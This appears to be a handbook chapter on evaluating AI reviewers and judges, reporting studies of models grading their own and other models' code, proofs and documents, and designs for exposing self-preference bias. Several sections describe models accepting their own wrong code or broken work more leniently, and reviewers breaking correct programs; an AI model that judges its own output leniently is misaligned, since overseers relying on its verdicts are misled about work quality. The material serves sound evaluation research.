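Later studies disagree about whether graders favour their own families. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found a negligible effect in university-level proofs after controlling for the human score, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the proof. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) had judges decide whether two proofs about a program were equivalent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly accepted proofs from its own family 9.6 points more often than proofs from other families, and Gemini 3 Flash 7.7 points more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were stricter with their own families, and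 GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted no proofs. These differences may have arisen because some families' errors were harder to spot.

Even the best model graders are less reliable than human experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and tested 20 models as graders. No model agreed with the human grades as closely as two human experts agreed with each other.

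## Reviewing code and documents with the same model or another

A critic that grades a proof leaves it as it was. A reviewer of code or documents often rewrites what it reads, so it can also spoil good work:

```
right after review = right before review + wrong drafts repaired − right drafts broken
```

Reviews of this kind are already common. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub. The AI product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different AI product reviewed it in 45,269. One product can run several models, though, and the study didn't measure whether the reviewers were right.

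### Claude and Codex review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in every combination of writer and reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, run in Codex, each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts without running any code. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, and had to return either the original program or a complete corrected version. Hidden tests determined whether each program was correct.

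| Writer | Draft alone | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts and 18.1 from Claude's review. Claude gained nothing from reviewing itself and lost 8.6 points when Codex reviewed its drafts. All three changes are statistically significant. Separating repairs from damage explains more:

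| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | +15 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +21 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −10 |

On Claude's drafts, the two reviewers made the same number of repairs and differed only in how many working programs they broke. The other model broke more, so a rule such as "always use another model" would have made Claude's programs worse. But the results don't show that reviewing with the same model is enough either. Claude's self-review left seven of its ten failures unrepaired and broke three working programs. On Codex's drafts, Codex left twelve failures unrepaired, while Claude left seven.

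Claude's advantage over Codex as a reviewer of Codex's drafts is uncertain. Claude succeeded on only six more programs (104 against 98), and the paper doesn't test this difference directly. The difference would be statistically significant only if Codex never succeeded on a problem where Claude failed (p = 0.03). Even one such problem would raise the p-value to 0.07. In addition, at least one of Claude's 26 repairs corrected no programming error and only removed formatting marks that had kept the tests from reading the program.

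Codex also had much less to gain from reviewing Claude. If it had repaired and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own, it would have repaired about six of the ten failures and broken about eight of the 106 working programs, a small net loss. It actually repaired fewer and broke more. Claude's few failures were probably on harder problems, which would make them harder to repair. It's less obvious why Codex broke 12% of Claude's working programs and only 7% of its own, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

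Xiang and colleagues suggest that Codex tends to start over when it is unsure, while Claude makes small local repairs. But they didn't count rewrites, and their example of Claude's careful style is a repair listed under Codex in their own table. The prompt may have caused some of the damage, because it required the reviewer to write out a program every time and included no separate step for deciding whether to change anything.

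### A different reviewer is usually also a stronger or weaker one

When Claude replaces Codex as the reviewer of Codex's drafts, the reviewer no longer shares the writer's weights and is also a better programmer. When Codex replaces Claude as the reviewer of Claude's drafts, the weights again differ, but the new reviewer is a weaker programmer. Reviewer strength is therefore a confound in both comparisons, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate it from the direction of the review.

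An average of 105 programs were right after Claude's reviews, compared with 97 after Codex's. The average was 101 whichever model wrote the draft. The two same-model pairings averaged 102 and the two mixed pairings 100. These rough comparisons suggest that the outcome depended mostly on which model reviewed, and hardly at all on whether it shared the writer's weights. A difference of two programs is far too small to show that same-model review is better, but the result still differs from that of the December 2025 study of 37 open models, where models gained least from checking themselves.

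A strong reviewer may be solving the problem again rather than checking the draft, since it is given the problem and must return a whole program. Claude solved 106 problems alone and 104 when it started from Codex's drafts, which suggests that the drafts were of little use to it. Claude alone was also cheaper, at about $0.23 per problem compared with $0.44 for a Codex draft and a Claude review. Codex did benefit from having a draft. It solved 83 problems alone, 98 when it reviewed its own drafts and 96 when it reviewed Claude's.

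In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) designed an experiment to separate these effects. On multiple-choice questions, most of the gain from a second model was consistent with a stronger model solving the question again, and sending the question straight to that model could work better than having it revise a weak draft. In programming, even a draft with no meaningful content helped by giving the reviewer a structure to fill in, but the content of a weak draft could do harm.

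Choosing two reviewers that are equally good at the task may not remove the confound. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives an example. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Both then reviewed answers by a third model, Haiku 5.5, which had 786 right.

| Reviewer | Right alone | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Right after review |
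|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

Haiku 4.5 made slightly more repairs but did so much damage that the result was worse than both the original answers and the answers it gave unaided. A model's score on a task is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well it reviews. The comparison doesn't isolate reviewing skill, though, because Haiku 4.5 belongs to the same model family as the writer and GPT-5.4-mini does not.

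### One review from each model

Two reviewers with similar scores can still be worth combining if they find different errors. Song tested this by extending the fresh-session experiment described earlier. Song gave the same 30 pieces by Claude, with their 150 planted errors, to three more reviewers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every piece three times with the original request and three times without it. With the 360 earlier reviews by Claude, this made 900 sessions.

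GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score, 32.3, compared with 28.6 for Claude in a fresh session. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two were equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash also came from a different family than Claude, but it was a weaker reviewer. It scored 24.0 with the request and 27.0 without it, no better than Claude reviewing in the original conversation.

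Claude and GPT-5.4 did find partly different errors. In their first runs, both with only the finished piece to read, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, of which 35 were the same:

| Two reviews | Errors found, of 150 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 | 56.7% |

This gain of 14 points from using a second model is statistically significant, but much of it may have come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding these errors rather than from diversity. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. A fairer test of diversity compares the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces where these were available, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap of about four points that could be due to chance.

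The overlap between reviews is some evidence that the models had different blind spots. Among the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both found 52% when the reviews came from separate Claude sessions, 46% when they came from Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% when they came from Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But overlap also falls when one reviewer finds many more errors than the other, so these figures don't measure differences in blind spots alone.

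Reviewer strength explains the results for documents less well. On the ten technical tutorials, all six setups with another model scored between 30.1 and 42.1, while the four with Claude scored between 17.4 and 24.5. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer overall, did better than Claude at reviewing Claude's tutorials. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest, at 40.7, compared with 37.2 for GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a model's familiarity with its own programming patterns helps it review code, while another model applies different expectations to a document. The study used only ten pieces of each kind and gave no estimates of uncertainty, so this explanation is a hypothesis to test.

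A different model can also make reviewing mistakes that the original model would not. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the other models' false alarms came from gaps in their own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist.

### What Song's audit found

Song checked the records of all 900 sessions before the final analysis. In one run of 30 same-conversation reviews, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song couldn't confirm that a model had written these descriptions, so the run was excluded. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to the other models, which the original scoring had counted as reviews that found no errors. The comparison between 56.7% and 42.7% doesn't include the excluded run, but it still relies on Claude reviews with no raw output to check against.

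Claude's results also varied a great deal between runs. Its three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. Mixed pairs did better whichever runs were used, finding 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, compared with 30.0% to 42.7% for pairs of Claude reviews. But the scoring program may have treated the models differently, because it could credit a comment just for pointing to the right line, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

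Song also repeated the comparison on public data from another benchmark, which covers 900 answers by older models. The mixed pair found 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two same-model reviews, a difference well within the range of chance. The task and models were too different for this to confirm or contradict the main result.

Such variation can mislead a small study. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran several code-review setups three times on each of eight cases. One setup found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14. The p-value for this difference was 0.017 if all 24 attempts were treated as independent, but 0.0625 after accounting for repeated runs on the same case. Two setups that began with identical prompts found 15 and 20 defects in their first round, so chance could produce a difference that looks like an effect.

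### Ten reviewers that could barely tell right from wrong

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested much newer models on changes to 140 real software projects. Ten models each contributed 109 wrong implementations that they had submitted as finished, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations in fresh sessions that didn't reveal who had written the code. The reviewers could write and run tests.

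| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Right code rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted most of the wrong code. The GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the right code. GPT-6 Astra must have given the same verdict to both versions in more than 80% of pairs, so its verdicts depended much more on the request than on whether the code worked. Opus 5.5 was the best at telling right code from wrong, but if an agent's code were right 80% of the time, approval by Opus 5.5 would raise the chance that a given piece was right to only about 83%.

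Cuadron and Gupta also found that the three GPT models judged their own code far more leniently than other models' code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'.

The models seem to be lenient towards their own code in general, whether or not it is correct, more than towards their own mistakes in particular. A preference for a familiar style could cause this. So could interpreting an ambiguous request the same way in both roles, which might also lead a model to reject correct code that follows a different interpretation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

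The pattern was weaker elsewhere. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of those written by other models. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 accepted their own wrong code about five percentage points more often than other models' wrong code. The remaining four models showed no clear difference.

A team that replaced a GPT model's self-review with a review by Opus 4.8 to avoid this leniency would probably let more wrong code through, because Opus 4.8 accepted about 95% of wrong code on average. Reviewers' general strictness also mattered more than favouritism in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), where three AI agents scored one another's research papers. Every agent got its lowest scores from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code, but Kimi Code did not rate its own papers above all the others.

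The code in Cuadron and Gupta's test was unusually hard to judge, because whoever wrote the wrong implementations had already considered them finished. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models did much better when asked the narrower question of whether code had security vulnerabilities. They flagged 70 of 89 programs that they had written themselves and that a mathematical proof had shown to be vulnerable. However, all 89 programs were vulnerable, so the test can't show how many safe programs the models would have flagged. That matters because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judge correct code as failing to meet its requirements.

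An outside test result was more useful than these reviews. Without feedback, the ten agents completed 51% of a series of 20 requests. When they were told only that verification had failed and were given one chance to repair the code, they completed 59%.

### Errors that depend on missing information

Some errors escape every reviewer because all of them lack the relevant knowledge. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one error in each of five short programs that depended on specialised rules, and had four reviewers check each program five times. Gemini caught the error on aircraft fuel reserves every time, while Claude and Codex never did. Claude's reviews gave the wrong values as the official rule. All four reviewers missed an error in a medical coding rule every time.

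The reviewers also included Amazon Q, which runs on an older Claude model. It always missed an error in a ship-numbering program that Claude always found. Five deliberately obscure errors can't establish how often any of this happens, but they show that a model from a different family can catch one error that the original model misses and still miss another. Tests written from the rules caught all five errors, though Zietsman notes that the comparison favoured the tests because the person who wrote them knew where the errors were.

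For documents, the missing information may be in the conversation that produced them. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) studied this with 47 software design documents, planting nine errors in each and pairing it with a scripted conversation in which a developer and an AI system had agreed on the design. Claude Opus reviewed every document in fresh sessions, some with the conversation presented as its own earlier exchange and others with only the document.

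| Type of error | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The error is visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

Farrag chose the contradictions in the middle row because a reader couldn't detect them from the document alone, so the 0.2% is expected. The 32-point gap for missing decisions is more informative. The bottom row suggests that the conversation didn't make Claude noticeably worse at spotting visible errors. This doesn't conflict with the bias Khullar and colleagues found, because Claude hadn't written these documents and had only read a conversation that presented it as their author.

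A five-stage document-only review, using a workflow from Google, did not make up for the missing conversation. It found 44.9% of the planted errors, compared with 50.4% for a single document-only review, and took about five times as long.

When a team switches from asking M in the same conversation to asking N, it often changes the information available to the reviewer as well as the model. If N receives only the finished document, it may not notice that the document omits a decision, which M could have checked in the conversation. If N receives the full conversation and does better than M did without it, the improvement may have little to do with the change of model.

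## Experimental designs that keep the control and expose the bias

A team can hold the model fixed and still test for bias. It needs either more pairings of generator and critic, or some answers whose quality it knows without asking a critic. If the handbook team compares prompts A and B on 200 questions, its main options are:

| Design | What it identifies | What it leaves mixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
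| M writes and judges | The change in M's verdicts between A and B | Better answers and a more lenient critic | 400 answers, 400 verdicts |
| M writes, M and N judge | Whether the change depends on the critic | Leniency towards M's own answers and tastes that M applies to everyone's | 400 answers, 800 verdicts |
| M and N write, both judge | Any extra change when generator and critic match | Favouritism, shared errors and honest differences of opinion | 800 answers, 1,600 verdicts |
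| Known answers or planted errors | How many wrong answers a critic passes and how many right ones it rejects | If the errors are planted, skill at finding those and skill at finding the generator's own | Writing and checking the errors |
| Human ratings of a sample | The critic's bias under each prompt | The critic's bias and the raters' | Hours of staff time |

### A second judge for stored answers

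The easiest addition to a one-model experiment is a second judge, because it only has to read answers that already exist. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* used one to check the scores used to train its critics. Qwen3-8B wrote four critiques and revisions for each of 200 writing prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then scored all 800 results separately under the same rules. The two judges agreed on a best result for 89.5% of the prompts. When both judges had a preference between two results, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time.

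The 89.5% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge could give several results the same top score and a single shared favourite counted as agreement. If each judge had picked two of the four results as favourites at random, they would have shared at least one for 83% of the prompts. The 77.9% is easier to interpret, because chance would give 50%. The judges still contradicted each other on more than a fifth of these pairs, so the paper's description of the rankings as "largely judge-invariant" seems generous.

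Neither judge had written any of the text, so this check couldn't reveal self-preference. A panel that tests for it needs at least one critic related to the generator and one that isn't. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, chose its panel this way. Some judges were related to the models trained as coaches, others to the models behind the training data, and one to neither.

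### Eight cells

Suppose that M and N both answer the handbook questions under both prompts, and that both models judge all the answers. Two prompts, two generators and two critics give eight pass rates, here with invented values:

| Generator | Critic | Prompt A | Prompt B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | M | 70% | 76% | +6 |
| M | N | 66% | 67% | +1 |
| N | M | 68% | 69% | +1 |
| N | N | 71% | 77% | +6 |

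Prompt B gains six points when a model judges its own answers, but only one point when the other model judges them. Most likely, B barely improves the answers and mostly makes each model more lenient towards its own. A team that used only M would report a six-point gain. If it repeated the experiment with N in both roles, it would get six points again and think it had replicated the result.

Adding N only as a critic would have given the team the top two rows, +6 and +1. Those two numbers could also arise if M simply liked quotations in anyone's answers. The second generator separates these explanations:

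| What prompt B does | M writes, M judges | M writes, N judges | N writes, M judges | N writes, N judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes each model more lenient towards itself | +6 | +1 | +1 | +6 |
| Appeals to M as a critic, whoever wrote the answer | +6 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| Improves M's answers much more than N's | +6 | +6 | +1 | +1 |

Measuring the five-point gap between matching and mixed pairings takes many questions. If the two critics disagree on 15% of the answers, the gap has a margin of error of about 5.4 points with 200 questions, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about 2.4 points.

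Counting two verdicts on one answer as independent observations would be a mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how much this matters with ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. In one set of simulated comparisons, 28% were statistically significant only when each vote was counted separately.

The cause of a real gap would also be unclear. M might favour familiar wording, accept misreadings that it made as a generator, or notice merits that N overlooks. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, had this problem when GPT-5.6-Sol ranked a related model second of nine and both other judges ranked it fourth. The researchers couldn't tell whether the judges disagreed about quality or GPT-5.6-Sol favoured a related model, and they called that model's combined ranking the least trustworthy number in their study.

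The team should also examine M and N separately, because opposite biases cancel in an average. Self-preference varied among the ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points on a seven-point scale.

### Full crossings in practice

*Gubernaut* (2026) has a design much like the eight cells. It measured the effect of a controller meant to regulate an AI agent's simulated emotions, using every pairing of four generators and four judges. The effect was no larger when a model judged itself, and for two of the four generators, the smallest effect was the one measured when the model judged itself. However, the self-judged effects ranged from 0.18 to 1.71, so an experiment with only one of these models would have been a poor guide to the effect on the others.

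*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a four-by-four crossing to test the judges. Afrasyab cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations. Four models replied, and each judged whether its own and the others' replies dealt properly with the missing information. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other judges approved 70% of them on average. But GPT-5.5 was also about five points more lenient than the other judges towards the other models' replies, so about 11 points of the 16-point gap were specific to its own replies.

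The estimate for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. For all four models together, Afrasyab compared the true matching of judges to generators with the 23 other possible matchings. The true matching gave the largest effect of the 24, so the p-value was 1/24, or about 0.04, which is the lowest this test can give with four judges and four generators.

Leaving out each model's own judge is one possible correction, but it means that each model faces a different set of three judges. Grok's replies, for example, are no longer scored by Grok, the strictest judge. Afrasyab therefore treats the result only as a check. GPT-5.5 came second when it was the only judge, and third both when the other three judged it and when all four did. Removing any one of the four judges didn't change the ranking.

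Crossing every judge with every generator can be inexpensive. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. Each model judged about 50 conversations from each of six generators, and the researchers put the total cost at about $213. Differences between judges accounted for 27% of the variation in verdicts, differences between generators for 11%, and particular pairings of judge and generator for only 3%.

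The conversations came from real users, so the 11% could arise because people bring different tasks to Claude than to GPT, or because the models write differently. To separate task from style, the researchers kept only the user's first message and the model's first reply, then replaced that reply with one written by the judge. With the original replies, the generator accounted for 2.8% of the variation, and Claude Opus 4.5's conversations looked the most like real use. With the judges' own replies, the generator's share fell to 1.0%, and the tasks from Opus's users looked the most like tests, which means Opus's style had hidden the effect of its users' tasks.

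The swap works best for comparing sets of tasks, since each judge supplies the replies for all of them. It is less reliable for measuring how much a generator's style adds, because it replaces that style with the judge's own. The handbook team doesn't need the swap if M and N answer the same questions, but would if it compared answers from a live service in which M handled refunds and N handled deliveries.

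Rotating critics, so that each answer goes to only one, requires fewer evaluations than having every critic judge every answer. But *CyclicJudge* points out that its rotation cancels only each judge's average leniency. The effects of particular judge-generator pairings, including self-preference, remain in the random error.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

A full crossing can't reveal a bias that all its critics share. If both M and N give credit for quotations without checking them, prompt B may gain six points in every pairing while the answers stay the same or get worse.

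Correlated errors make such agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Suppose two such critics are each wrong on 8% of answers. If their errors were independent, a verdict they shared would be wrong 0.8% of the time. At a correlation of 0.56, the joint error formula gives 5.1%, compared with 8% for a single critic.

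Critics can also agree without paying much attention to the answer. For example, two critics that pass every answer agree perfectly. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes this point formally and reports that seven judges were much more consistent (0.945) than responsive to real changes in a text (0.319). In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges agreed on 92.6% of verdicts when they did not have the correct answers and only 79.1% when they did. The paper attributes the higher figure to a prompt that pushed the judges towards the same verdicts.

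Afrasyab's study shows that outside reviewers can reject replies that every judge approved. In a sample that clinicians also rated, all four judges approved 31 replies. Two independent clinicians approved 74% and 84% of those 31.

When model judges agree on a ranking, the ranking can still be correct. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three human annotators all ranked three experimental settings in the same order. The judges' scores for individual cases matched the human scores poorly, although the judges agreed with one another more than the humans did. The judges' ranking is credible because it matched the human ranking.

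### Known answers and planted errors

With an answer key, the handbook team can find the errors that all critics accept. It can count how many wrong answers M accepts, how many N accepts, and how many both accept.

When there is no answer key, researchers often plant errors, but good ones are hard to make. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of it. Litvak made harder errors by deleting text as well as changing it. The best system then found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, and comparing the systems' reviews would not have revealed them.

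Planted errors also need checking. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. Litvak did not check all 100 planted errors in detail or count false alarms. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, planted 120 errors in correct solutions and showed each judge the altered step and the original separately. It counted a success only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original, to avoid rewarding judges that object to everything.

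The same study shows why testing for favouritism isn't enough. Leaving out the judge from a model's own family changed the model's score by at most 0.006, yet every judge accepted 90% to 97% of incorrect steps from nearly all the models.

Planted errors are also a poor test of shared errors, because the generator didn't make them. To learn whether M accepts its own mistakes, the team has to collect wrong answers that M wrote and have people label them.

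### Human ratings on a sample

People don't have to label everything. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate a judge's systematic error, then corrects the judge's scores for a much larger set. For a pass rate, the basic formula is:

```
corrected pass rate = critic's pass rate on all answers
                    + average of (human verdict − critic's verdict) on the sample
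```

Suppose model M grades its own answers and passes 65% of those written under prompt A and 71% under prompt B. Staff check a random sample from each prompt and find that M's pass rate is five points too high for A and nine too high for B. The corrected rates are 60% and 62%, so B's gain is two points instead of six. The team needs a sample for each prompt because a correction based only on A's answers would miss the larger bias under B.

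Estimating the correction precisely takes many human labels. If M and the staff disagree on 15% of answers, 100 labels per prompt leave a margin of error of about 11 points on the correction to B's gain. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,900 labels per prompt. A small sample can therefore expose a large bias but can't settle a two-point difference. However, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that correcting a large number of model verdicts can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, depending on the judge's accuracy.

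A judge's agreement with human ratings also depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings by three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. For the handbook team, the right raters are probably the employees who know the rules, even if customers' ratings would be cheaper.

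*CSWBench* used human ratings to test for favouritism. GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged stories by twelve models, including their own, and three people rated a sample. For 180 short stories, the GPT judge's scores on a 20-point scale differed from the human ratings as follows (the last two figures follow from the published differences):

| Stories by | GPT judge's score minus human rating |
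|---|---|
| The judge itself | +0.55 |
| Two other GPT models | +0.62 |
| Other families | +0.10 |

The GPT judge gave about half a point extra to stories from across the GPT family, not especially to its own. For longer stories, its estimated self-preference ranged from −1.4 to +1.5 points, too wide a range to support a conclusion either way.

The researchers then dropped each judge's scores for its own stories and, separately, the GPT judge's scores for the whole GPT family. Neither change altered the order of the twelve models. The second check supports the ranking more strongly for the short stories than for the longer ones. For the short stories, the GPT models lost the more lenient judge's scores while their rivals kept them, yet the GPT models stayed at the top. For the longer stories, the GPT judge was the stricter of the two, so dropping its scores tended to help the GPT models.

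The unchanged ranking also makes the favouritism less certain. To keep their places in the short-story ranking, the two other GPT models must have averaged above 15.30 on DeepSeek's scores alone. Given their published averages, this means the two judges' scores for these models differ by at most about 0.34 on average. If the human-rated stories are typical, DeepSeek therefore overrated these models too, by at least 0.28 points, although it generally scored stories below the human ratings. Some of the half-point may reflect a preference for GPT stories that both judges share and the human raters don't.

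### When one model is enough

A one-model design is enough when something other than the critic measures the result. A team can test two review prompts with the same model as generator and critic if it grades the final answers with an answer key, software tests or a fixed script. The model's bias as a critic is then part of what the experiment tests.

Another experiment in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* uses such a design to isolate what a critique contributes. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts with different feedback, and the writing benchmark's evaluator scored the revisions. The critic was also Qwen3-8B before its training.

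| Feedback on the draft | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A critique of some other draft | +0.55 |
| A critique of this draft | +2.78 |

Revising without a critique accounts for about one point of the gain. The mismatched critiques came from the same critic in the same style but did poorly, which suggests that the rest of the gain comes from comments specific to the draft. The team could run this control with M alone by shuffling M's critiques between answers.

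One model can also be enough when the question is only about that model. If the company will use M as its critic in any case, it can use a set of labelled answers to find out which rule list works better for M. Whether N would have ranked the lists the same way doesn't matter for that decision.

A one-model run is an inexpensive way to narrow 50 candidate prompts to two or three, and the team can then run the eight cells and collect human labels for only those. This screening may discard a good prompt that M undervalues. A prompt that shows a large gain in screening still needs the later checks, since it can raise scores just by making the answers longer.
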